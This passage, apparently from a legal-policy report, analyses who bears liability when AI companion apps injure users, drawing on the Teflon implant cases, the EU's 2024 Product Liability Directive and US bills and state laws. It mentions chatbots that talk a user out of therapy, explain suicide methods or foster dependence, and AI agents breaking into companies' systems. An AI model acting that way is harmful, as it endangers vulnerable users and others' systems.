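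Implant patenting might have fallen for other reasons, such as patients becoming wary of all implants. To test this, Galasso and Luo compared American firms with foreign firms, which sold to the same American patients but could more easily buy materials abroad. Implant patenting by American firms fell significantly relative to patenting by foreign firms. Hospital records also showed no clear drop in implant operations. The timing fits the supply explanation less well, because the decline began in 1990, before many suppliers had left, though manufacturers may have anticipated the shortage.

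The suppliers' own research did not suffer. Patenting of the polymers used in implants did not fall, even at DuPont, which had much larger markets for them. The suppliers faced the legal risk, but it was the implant makers who were harmed by it.

After the Act, implant patenting by American firms returned to its earlier level relative to other devices within four or five years. Galasso and Luo call this only suggestive evidence of the Act's effect, because manufacturers had also found new materials and offered suppliers better indemnities. Patenting did not rise above that earlier level, which suggests that the missing inventions were lost, not just delayed.

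None of this shows whether patients were better or worse off. Vitek had patented Proplast, so anyone measuring progress by patents would count it. Galasso and Luo also found a fall in applications to the FDA for high-risk devices, but the FDA had authorised Vitek's jaw implant, so fewer applications could also mean fewer harmful devices. They estimate that the missing devices would have brought patients, hospitals and manufacturers at least $4.1 billion a year in benefits. That figure does not fully account for the injuries avoided because bad implants never reached patients.

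The result also should not be taken as a general rule about liability. Two earlier studies, one by Galasso and Luo, found that greater liability risk tends to go with more research, perhaps because liability rewards safer designs. In the more recent *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo found that after lawsuits over one type of device, firms introduced fewer new products of that type but not of others, and did not slow their patenting. The jaw implant suits did wider damage because many kinds of implant depended on the same few suppliers.

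### What model suppliers can take from DuPont's victories

A company that sells a general-purpose model to thousands of customers can use much of Bowman's reasoning, since it can't become an expert in toys, therapy and romance. DuPont and General Electric kept their protection even though they knew what their customer was making, which helps a model supplier whose customer openly sells AI companions.

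The defence is strongest when the app builder has changed the model a lot. Chai's retraining of GPT-J was comparable to Vitek's treatment of Teflon resin, and EleutherAI had published a warning much as DuPont had. A supplier's defence is also stronger if the customer is an expert. Character.AI's founders had worked on language models at Google, as Homsy had worked at DuPont. Under *Webb*, Google might not have needed to warn them because of their expertise, but it would still have to prove that it reasonably relied on them to warn users.

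Model suppliers also have the same reason to leave the market that DuPont had. Persona apps may bring a large model company little revenue, while a single suit over a child's death can cost millions to defend. Galasso and Luo name artificial intelligence as a field where large suppliers might withdraw from risky customers. But an app builder can keep using a downloaded open-weight model indefinitely, whereas an implant maker's stockpile of Teflon eventually runs out. Losing some companion apps would also harm the public much less than a shortage of heart valves.

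### Where the comparison works against them

Teflon was inert, and DuPont could not have redesigned it for jaws without making a different material. A model supplier can train its model to respond differently to a suicidal teenager and still sell it for writing code or translating letters. If a safer version would have cost little and served other customers just as well, the supplier can't say the danger is inherent in the model. This argument against the supplier is harder to apply to sexual or violent fiction, which many adult users want.

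*Ramos* may be a greater threat to suppliers. If an app builder has barely changed the model, a family could compare the model's words to the fumes from the foundry's metal, because both came from the supplied material itself in a use the supplier allowed. The supplier would answer that the app is a different product, with its own characters, memory and design. The family's argument is stronger if the harm came from one reply that explained a method of suicide, while the supplier's is stronger if it came from months of dependence that the builder encouraged with notifications and stored memories.

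The comparison with DuPont is also weak on warnings. DuPont had no practical way to reach Vitek's patients, but a supplier that sells online access to its model generates the text on the user's screen and could include a crisis line number in it. An app builder also has a commercial reason to leave out reminders that a character isn't real, so a supplier that relies on the builder to give them may not be acting reasonably under *Webb*. Even if the supplier wins on this point, it defeats only the claim that it failed to warn, and the family can still argue that the model's design was defective.

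Bowman thought it especially unfair to make DuPont pay for a product that contained only a few cents' worth of its material. A company that sells access to an AI model may receive a large part of what an app earns, so it can charge risky customers more or require them to carry insurance. It can also change the model after a complaint, whereas DuPont could do nothing about Teflon already in a patient's jaw. A publisher of free open-weight models is much closer to DuPont in both respects.

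Finally, DuPont could assume that the FDA would examine Vitek's implant before patients received it. The FDA's checks did not protect Vitek's patients, but they made it more reasonable for DuPont to leave the medical judgment to others. A persona app normally reaches American users without any such review, so its model supplier has less reason to trust that somebody else has checked it.

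## The European Union's new product liability rules for software and AI components

DuPont's main argument, that the danger lay in Vitek's design and not in the Teflon, is also a defence in the European Union, but there the supplier has to prove it. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software, including AI, as a product and can require the maker of a defective component to pay an injured person's whole loss. Member states must write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026.

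### Old products, new products and late countries

The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December". The old 1985 rules cover only products launched before 9 December, so neither set of rules would have covered a product launched on that day. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the date.

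A companion app launched in 2024 therefore stays under the old rules, at least at first. But a substantially modified product counts as a new one, and the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) extend this to software updates. An app builder that replaces its model and thereby makes the app riskier could bring it under the new rules, which gives builders a reason to call such updates minor.

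By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished their national laws, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey of all 27 countries, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five, including Spain, had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) notes that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December.

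France had published no draft by late summer. In November its government introduced a 52-article bill adapting French law to various EU rules while an earlier bill of the same kind was still pending, according to actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l'avenir incertain*. France looks very unlikely to pass its law on time.

Delay matters because nobody can enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until France transposes the Directive, its judges must interpret the existing Civil Code in line with it as far as the wording allows. The Code's rules on defective products do not mention software.

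### A companion app from Paris

Suppose France has put the new rules into national law and a Paris company then launches a companion app. The company writes the characters, the memory and the filters. The replies come from an American supplier's model, which the company pays to use online. The company has used the supplier's training tool to adapt the model for affectionate conversation. A 20-year-old woman in Lyon talks to one character for months. It tells her that her friends don't understand her and that therapy would come between her and the character. A psychiatrist diagnoses severe depression, and she loses a year's income. Her losses total 120,000 euros.

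Her illness counts as damage because the Directive's definition of personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Loneliness or an unhealthy attachment without a diagnosis would not count. Money she had spent on the app would not count either, since the Directive does not cover purely financial loss. National law determines whether she can also claim for suffering, and French courts award money for it.

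**The app builder** is the manufacturer. Any firm that sells someone else's software under its own name is also a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes this point about companies selling AI agents. The builder is liable for the whole app, including any defective component it chose to integrate, so it cannot defend itself by blaming the model.

The builder would argue that the app was as safe as the public is entitled to expect. A court would consider how people foreseeably use the app and the needs of the people it is meant for. Advertising to lonely people would count against the builder. A notice that the characters aren't real would help only a little, because under the recitals a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The builder could also say that the user's depression had other causes, or that she was partly at fault, which can reduce what it owes.

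### Is a model on a distant server a component?

**The model supplier** is liable if its model was a defective component that the builder integrated within the "manufacturer's control" and that made the app defective.

The supplier would argue that it sold a service, and the Directive does not apply to services as such. This argument is weak. The Directive's recitals treat software as a product even when customers use it through the cloud. A component can be intangible, and it can be connected to the product without being inside it. The definition of a component also covers a "related service", a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions, and a companion app can't reply without its model.

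A component is within the "manufacturer's control" if the manufacturer integrates it or consents to someone else doing so. The Paris company therefore controls the American model in the legal sense, even though it can't see inside it. A manufacturer also keeps control of its own product for as long as it can update it. The supplier is normally not liable for defects that arose after launch, unless they came from software within its control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The recitals discuss missing updates mainly in connection with security holes, so it is less clear that a supplier must also correct a model that turns out to flatter people into delusions.

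The supplier's best defence is to prove that the defect came from the app's design or the builder's instructions. It could run the same conversations through the model without the builder's character description and training examples. If the plain model's replies urge the woman to see a doctor, the fault probably lies with the builder in Paris. If they also talk her out of therapy, the defence fails.

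American law allows claims against a parts supplier that substantially participated in integrating its part into a product, even if the part itself was not defective. The Directive has no equivalent, so a supplier whose model was not defective is not liable as a component maker, however closely it worked with the app builder. A claimant with allegations like Megan Garcia's against Google would have to show that the model was defective, or argue that Google helped develop the app and was therefore one of its manufacturers.

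### Adapted models and free models

A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Unless product safety law sets a different threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not anticipated in the original risk assessment, and also changes or increases the danger.

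The American supplier can't easily use this rule to shift liability for the model to the Paris company. It consented to the modification by providing the training tool, and a modification made with its consent is within its control. If its risk assessment mentioned companion apps, it also foresaw the change.

The answer is less certain for downloaded weights. A licence that lets anyone modify the model looks like consent to modifications. The recitals provide that a manufacturer does not consent to a connection with another product merely by making it technically possible, but they contain no equivalent statement about modifications. A publisher would argue that the same principle applies, and that giving strangers general permission should not leave it responsible for whatever they do.

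The exemption for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity fairly clearly covers EleutherAI's GPT-J. A firm that builds a commercial app on such a model is still liable for the model's defects, so a victim can claim against that firm under these rules, but not against the model's developer, which might have had more money to pay damages.

It is doubtful that the exemption covers large companies that publish model weights for free. The European Union's definition requires that users be free to use, modify and redistribute the software, and a licence that prohibits certain uses may not meet it. Supplying software is commercial if the supplier charges a price, or receives personal data in exchange and uses it for more than security or compatibility. The text does not settle whether giving a model away to attract cloud customers is also commercial, though it very likely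 is.

### European stand-ins and the other firms

When a manufacturer is outside the Union, an injured person can also sue its importer and its authorised representative in Europe. Several American suppliers contract with European customers through an Irish subsidiary, which might count as the importer. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, requires foreign suppliers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the Union. Under the Directive, anyone with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for the manufacturer counts as a representative, so a small firm that agreed to handle paperwork could apparently owe damages for a defective model. Such a firm would be wise to ask for insurance before it accepts the mandate.

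If a product has no importer or representative, a company that stores and ships it can be liable. This doesn't affect apps, but it could matter a lot for a physical product such as a talking toy bear from Singapore.

**The cloud provider** might technically supply a related service, since the app would not run without its machines. But the woman would have to show that the hosting was defective and made the app unsafe, which she could not do if the servers worked as promised. The same difficulty arose with Google's chips in *Garcia*, and the directive's text makes it explicit.

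**The app store** would probably escape liability too. A distributor is liable only if it fails to name a responsible firm in the Union, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request, and the Paris company is easy to identify. This rule covers an online marketplace only if it made the product look like its own or its agent's.

Investors are not on the list of liable firms. The woman could sue them only under ordinary French law, and she would have to prove that they did something wrong themselves.

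### Harmful text as a defect

All the defendants would probably cite this sentence from the recitals: "Information is not, however, to be considered a product". Its background is a 2021 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about the Austrian newspaper *Krone*. A columnist recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain but mistakenly told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

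On this view, a character's words are like the column. The comparison would be quite close if the app had given one wrong medicine dose, but it fits the woman's case badly. The court treated the advice as a service separate from the physical newspaper, whereas a companion app's replies are what the software does when it runs. The recitals exclude the *content* of media files and e-books, which somebody wrote beforehand. They also provide that a manufacturer should remain liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

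She could also partly avoid the problem by relying on design choices, such as a memory that stored her doubts about her friends or the lack of any response to signs of illness. Judge Conway drew a similar line in Florida, where it was also hard to apply, because discouraging therapy is both a behaviour of the software and text it produces. National judges will probably have to refer the question to the Court of Justice, so a reliable answer may be years away.

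### Proving it

Under the Directive, the woman must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the defendant to compile scattered records in a readable form. These rules do not cover third parties, so she has a reason to sue the model supplier as well as the builder, if only to see its test results.

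The court must presume that the app was defective if any of these conditions is met:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence it was obliged to disclose;
- the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

If the app was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume the causal link. This could work well where an app explained suicide methods and the user tried one. Depression has many causes, so the woman would more likely need a further rule for technically or scientifically complex cases. If proof is excessively difficult for her despite the disclosure, she need only show that a defect, or the link, is likely. One example of such difficulty the European Union gives is having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. A defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

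One remaining defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what the company itself knew, so a supplier gains nothing under this defence by avoiding research into its model's dangers. The defence looks weak for companion apps because people have been writing about users' attachment to chatbots since the 1960s. Member states can keep existing rules that exclude the defence, and Finland will do so, according to Reed Smith.

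### Who ends up with the bill

If the court finds both the builder and the supplier liable and the builder has only 30,000 euros, the woman can collect all 120,000 from the supplier, because liability is joint and several. The supplier can then try to recover a share from the builder under national law. In a Florida negligence case, she would have borne the builder's unpaid share herself.

No contract can reduce what a firm owes her, and no national law can cap it. Indemnities still count between the firms.

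If a small firm supplies a defective software component and the manufacturer has agreed not to seek reimbursement from it, that agreement is binding. A small firm has fewer than 50 employees and no more than 10 million euros in annual turnover or assets, counting the companies it is linked to. The rule could protect a startup that sells a character engine to a large toymaker, although the victim can still sue the startup. The rule does not protect the Paris company, which made the final product, or the American supplier, which is far too big.

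If every liable firm is insolvent, the woman may get nothing. The Directive allows member states to create compensation schemes for such cases, "preferably not funded by public revenue", but it does not require them to. It also does not require builders to buy insurance.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act sets out what firms must do before anyone is hurt. Suppliers of general-purpose models must give firms that build on their models documentation of what those models can and can't do, though many open-source models are exempt. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explained in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Suppliers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

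Closer cooperation is compulsory only for high-risk systems. The firm that offers such a system and the suppliers of its parts must agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). A text-only companion usually isn't high-risk, but one that reads emotions from a user's voice may be.

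The Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI, and since February 2025 it has banned systems that exploit people's age or disability in seriously harmful ways. It gives injured people no right to compensation, but a breach could lead a court to presume that a product was defective. The woman's lawyers might argue this if the supplier had hidden a known weakness from the Paris company. The supplier would answer that a duty to share documents is not a safety rule meant to prevent depression.

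### The withdrawn directive and the complaints from both sides

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal and formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026).

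The woman in Lyon loses little by this, because the product rules already give her similar help. People whose harm those rules don't cover, such as discrimination or a purely financial loss, lose more, and so do businesses, which cannot claim under the rules.

Technology companies objected that strict liability was designed for physical goods and would expose software makers to unpredictable claims. The law firm Covington (2025) expects more claims, partly because the Directive covers software and psychological harm. Reed Smith warns that companies may have to disclose advice from their in-house lawyers, which is not confidential in many member states. The ban on caps also makes the risk harder to insure. Supporters can reply that claimants still carry the burden of proof and that judges must protect trade secrets. The Commission must report on the availability of insurance by the end of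 2030, which seems late for a young company looking for cover in 2027.

BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, wanted to require manufacturers to prove that their products were safe. Lawmakers refused, and the recitals describe the lighter standard for complex cases as a way of "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". The consumer groups have a point that "excessive difficulties" is vague, since courts could interpret it differently. Finland and Sweden have already proposed less demanding wording, and Reed Smith doubts whether the Directive allows it.

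Members of the European Parliament argued over AI liability again in October 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new AI liability law. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, answered that the AI Act was already a full rulebook and that Europe needed less regulation. But the AI Act's fines do not pay for an injured person's treatment. The better reply to van Sparrentak is that the new Directive already treats an AI app much like the charger when the app injures a person, damages private property or destroys private data.

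## American bills and state laws: the AI LEAD Act, the RISE Act and companion chatbot rules

The nearest American counterpart to the European directive is only a bill. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue the firms that develop them. Three months earlier Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, had introduced the *RISE Act of 2025*, which would protect some developers from lawsuits. Neither bill seems to have got far. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed that bill as "Introduced" in August 2026, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* listed Lummis's bill as in committee that June. Both will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January.

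California already has two relevant laws, both in force since 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, places safety duties on whoever operates a companion chatbot. The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which began as a bill called AB 316, stops defendants from blaming the AI itself. The four measures cover different firms:

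| | App builder | Model supplier | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Liable for a defective app | Liable for a defective model | Unclear; depends on whether it "operates" the AI |
| RISE Act (bill) | Immune when a licensed professional uses its tool for a client | Immune on the same condition | Not mentioned |
| SB 243 (law) | Has the duties, as operator | Has them only for companions it offers to users itself | Probably has none |
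| AB 316 (law) | Loses one defence | Loses one defence | Loses it only if it developed, modified or used the AI |

### Developers and deployers in the AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, and a deployer as anyone who uses or operates one. The definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover both a model and an app built on it. A family could therefore sue both the model supplier, as the developer of the model, and the app builder, as the developer of the app and a deployer of the model.

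If Smirks and Pangs succeeds in buying Character.AI's platform, the word "owns" would make it a developer. The word would not cover investors, who own shares in a company and not its software. "Designs" might help a claimant like Megan Garcia. If she could prove that Google helped design Character.AI, she could call Google a developer of the app without needing the component-part rule.

The bill gives four grounds for holding a developer liable:

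- it was careless in designing the system;
- it carelessly failed to give adequate instructions or warnings;
- the system did not live up to an express promise about it;
- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way, however careful the developer had been.

"Design" includes the choice of training data, fine-tuning and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system, so a supplier could not defeat a design claim by showing that nobody intended its model to discourage therapy.

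A claimant who challenges the design would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. The bill drafts this requirement poorly, attaching it to the carelessness ground but wording it in the language of strict liability, so judges would have to decide whether it applies to both. California's consumer-expectations test has no such requirement. Claimants there could still use that test, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict and lets states offer stronger protection.

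An AI system that breaks an applicable safety statute would count as defective with respect to the risks the statute addresses. A companion app without the suicide protocol that SB 243 requires might therefore be defective under federal law too. The model inside the app is less likely to count as defective, since SB 243 regulates the platform.

The bill also covers emotional distress, whereas the European directive requires medically recognised damage to health. Claimants would have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause, and for children this period would not start until they turned 18. Courts would presume that a risk was not obvious to a user under 18, which would make it harder for a developer to argue that a child needed no warning.

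### When an app builder would answer for the model

A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified the system, or if it caused the harm by intentionally using the system contrary to its intended use. A modification is substantial only if it changes the system's purpose or design in a way that the developer did not authorise and could not reasonably have anticipated. Using the system as the developer intended does not count as modification or misuse.

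These rules would make a supplier's usage policy very important. Google bars customers from using its models in services aimed at people under 18, so a toymaker that did so anyway might be liable for the model's defects. OpenAI allows its models in children's toys, so FoloToy could argue that it had used GPT-4o as OpenAI intended. Suppliers would therefore have a reason to declare narrow intended uses while still selling to everyone. The strict liability ground limits this tactic because it covers foreseeable misuse, and a supplier that knowingly sells to companion apps would struggle to argue that it could not foresee its model being used for companionship.

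The bill would treat publishers of open-weight models more harshly than the European Union does, because it has no exemption for free software. EleutherAI's licence for GPT-J allowed anyone to modify the model, so Chai's retraining was arguably authorised. If it was, it would not count as a "substantial modification", and EleutherAI could not use it as a complete defence. Chai would still be liable as the developer of its own app, and a claimant suing EleutherAI would have to show that GPT-J was defective when EleutherAI released it. But a research group that gave a model away would have to defend itself in court, much as DuPont did.

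### Insolvent and foreign developers

If a developer is insolvent or outside the court's reach, the AI LEAD Act would let the claimant recover from the deployer whatever the developer would have owed. If the developer is in court and can pay, the judge would have to dismiss a deployer that had neither modified nor misused the system. A deployer that paid in the developer's place could seek reimbursement from the developer, including legal fees, though an insolvent developer could repay little.

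This rule suits cases such as a hospital using a startup's diagnostic software. It does much less for victims of persona apps, where the firm that cannot pay is usually the app builder and the firm with money is upstream. The supplier of a non-defective model would not have to pay in place of a bankrupt app builder.

The cloud provider might have to pay, however. It runs the app's software for other people, so a claimant could argue that it "operates" the app and is a deployer. If Character Technologies could not pay, Google's cloud business could then owe everything that company would have owed, even if Google had done nothing wrong. Durbin and Hawley probably did not intend this. A court could avoid it by deciding that a firm operates an AI system only if it controls how people use the system, but a clearer definition would be safer.

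The bill's rule for shared fault is also confusing. A developer and a deployer that both contributed to the harm would be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". The opening words would make each firm liable for the whole loss, as in the European directive, but the rest of the phrase limits each to its own portion. A supplier responsible for 30 percent of a 10 million dollar loss would owe 10 million on the first reading and 3 million on the second. The difference would matter greatly to the victim of a bankrupt app builder, who could recover the other 7 million from the supplier only on the first reading.

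Contracts could not remove these liabilities. Developers could not make deployers waive rights, and neither could use their terms for users to rule out a forum for claims or unreasonably limit liability. This could invalidate clauses like OpenAI's, which caps liability at twelve months' fees. The effect on indemnities that customers give their suppliers is less clear, since these do not limit what the victim can claim.

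Before offering its system in the United States, a foreign developer would have to appoint a permanent US resident as its agent to receive legal papers. The US attorney general could seek an injunction against a developer that had not done so, but this would do little about weights that Americans had already downloaded. Unlike an authorised representative under the European directive, the agent would not be liable for damages, so a family could serve papers on a Singaporean toymaker and still collect nothing. The family's best option might be to sue the deployer, which would be liable in place of a foreign developer that the court could not reach.

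The bill would apply to every suit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. The National Law Review said this raises concerns about due process and fairness. Firms cannot go back and test a 2023 model before its release, or charge its customers more for the risk.

### The RISE Act's protection for professional tools

Lummis wrote her bill for doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers who use AI in their work. She argued that they should keep the duty to check the system's output and stand behind their advice (Office of Sen. Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). The developer would be immune from claims over the system's errors unless it had been reckless or committed wilful misconduct. Lummis denied that this was "blanket immunity".

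To qualify for immunity, a developer would have to publish a model card describing the system's training data, tests, limits and risks, and a specification of its intended behaviour. The specification would have to include hidden instructions such as the system prompt, and the developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety. The developer would also have to tell professionals about known failures. If it released a new version or discovered a serious new failure, it would have 30 days to update the documents, and would lose immunity if its delay caused harm.

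A companion app would almost never qualify for the RISE Act's protection, which applies only when a licensed professional uses the tool while serving a client. A teenager talking to a character has not engaged a professional, even if the character calls itself a therapist, because the character has no licence. The closest case would be a therapist who recommends a companion app to a patient between sessions, but there the patient uses the app, and the therapist may never see the replies. The bill expressly does not affect state claims over non-professional use.

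Extending the RISE Act's immunity to persona apps would not make sense either. A doctor can recognise a wrong dose and usually has insurance if a patient sues. Persona app users have no such professional to catch errors or to sue, so they would bear the loss. The act's disclosure rules would suit persona apps much better. A family might learn from a published specification how the app builder had set a character to respond when a user mentioned suicide.

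### Who is the operator under SB 243?

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship. Because the definition depends on what the system can do, a general assistant may qualify. The law exempts customer service bots, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants, but probably not a talking toy bear that remembers a child.

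The operator must say that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable user could be misled. It must have a published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content that includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also display a reminder at least every three hours. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. From July 2027 it must report each year how often it referred users to crisis services.

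Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. If each missed reminder counts separately, 200 of them could cost an operator $200,000. Actual losses would be far larger in a death case. The law also leaves all other legal claims open.

An operator is anyone who "makes a companion chatbot platform available" to users in California. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that this covers more than the developers of chatbots. It is doubtful that it also covers model suppliers. For example, OpenAI supplies a model to a toymaker, which then makes the companion available to the child. A claimant could argue that OpenAI is also an operator because it generates every reply, but other parts of the law refer to an operator's chatbot on "its" platform and are written for a company that can show notices and may know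 the user's age. A model supplier usually fits that description only when it runs its own consumer app.

A cloud provider fits the definition even less well, because it makes computers available to the app builder. Read literally, the definition fits the app store better than either of them, since the store makes the app available to the user. But the store cannot run a suicide protocol inside someone else's app, and a court would probably conclude that the legislature meant the firm that controls the service.

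Assembly amendments significantly narrowed the law's requirements, added the product exemptions and removed outside audits, according to the California Senate's *SB 243* (2025). The law's sponsor, Senator Steve Padilla, later proposed stricter rules on sexual material in a follow-up bill, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300* describes these as duties of platform operators too.

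### AB 316 and the autonomous machine

AB 316 does apply to model suppliers, because it bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no case in which that defence had worked. As an example of an attempt, it cited a Canadian case in which Air Canada called its chatbot a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay a passenger $812.02.

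The law creates no new liability. A family must still prove negligence or a defect, and a supplier can still argue that the app builder's instructions caused the harm or that another firm was more at fault. The technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared that courts would exclude evidence on those points, and lawmakers amended the bill to protect it. Lawmakers also left suppliers free to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Judges will have to separate that argument from the forbidden defence that the model acted by itself, because saying that nobody could have predicted a reply comes close to saying that the model acted by itself.

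### Different duties in other states

Some states do put duties directly on model developers, but those duties concern much larger disasters. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) groups California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 together as frontier-safety statutes. They closely resemble the federal bill it summarises, which covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The death of one teenager is far below that threshold. A family might still use a developer's published safety documents as evidence of what the developer knew.

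Colorado moved in the other direction. Its 2024 AI Act had imposed duties of care on developers and deployers of systems that make important decisions about people, such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued to block the act. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that relies on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, as complaining that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

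### What federal preemption would leave of injury suits

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states with the loss of some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement arguing that laws like Colorado's are invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. These actions target laws about AI, while most injury suits rest on much older rules that apply to every business.

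The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of recommendations to Congress from March 2026, would matter more to upstream firms if Congress adopted it. States could still enforce generally applicable laws against AI developers, including laws that protect children, but they could not penalise developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". If that restriction covered damages as well as fines, a model supplier could use it against a claim that it had aided an app builder's wrongdoing or negligently supplied a reckless customer. A claim that the model itself was defective should survive, because it concerns the supplier's own conduct.

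The leading bill in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. The bill would bar states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers to address catastrophic risk. States could still apply general laws, regulate deployers and protect minors from AI, so the bill would not block SB 243.

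The FRONTIER Act's section on state law does not mention injury suits, so suppliers could argue that it blocks them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a ban on state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked injury claims, because finding a manufacturer liable means deciding what it should have done. The suppliers' argument would probably fail, because negligence and product liability are general laws and a companion's conversations are outside the three areas. Adding a sentence that preserves injury claims would remove the doubt.

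Earlier drafts went further. One would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Trahan has since moved the other way, calling on 19 November for "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January, so a broad ban on state rules now looks less likely.

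### The argument over liability upstream

Durbin argues that the AI LEAD Act is needed because companies will not police themselves. In the Office of Sen. Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims Against AI Companies*, he predicted that lawsuits "will force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary, *AI LEAD Act*, the bill would not prescribe how to build an AI system. On this view, developers know best which precautions are worth the cost, and the law only has to make developers pay when they choose badly.

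Supporters also argue that the law should treat AI like other products. The trial lawyers' association wants victims to have their day in court "just as they can with any other product", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. The association's members would earn fees from such suits, but that doesn't affect the argument's merit. The bill's findings also express concern that small businesses could otherwise pay for defects in a model they had no way to inspect.

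Opponents base their case on how many people can use a model and how varied their uses are. The White House warns that vague standards and "open-ended liability" would lead to excessive litigation. It also argues that the fifty states should not each set their own rules for model development, which it considers inherently interstate and important to foreign policy and national security. It does not think a developer should have to pay because someone else used its model to break the law.

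That objection is strong when an app builder has removed a model's safeguards or lied about its users' ages. It is much weaker when a supplier's unmodified model gives a child instructions for finding knives, because the family's complaint is then about the supplier's own product.

Both bills' sponsors say they want predictable liability. The RISE Act's findings say unclear liability slows the adoption of AI, and the AI LEAD Act's findings say "unpredictable allocations of liability" endanger the public and small firms. The AI LEAD Act would make liability less predictable than its sponsors promise unless they fix its rule on shared fault.

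## How the placement of liability changes safety spending upstream

Senator Durbin's prediction that lawsuits will make AI companies build safer products assumes that the firm owing damages can both pay them and reduce the danger. With persona apps, the firm that can pay is often not the firm that can reduce the danger.

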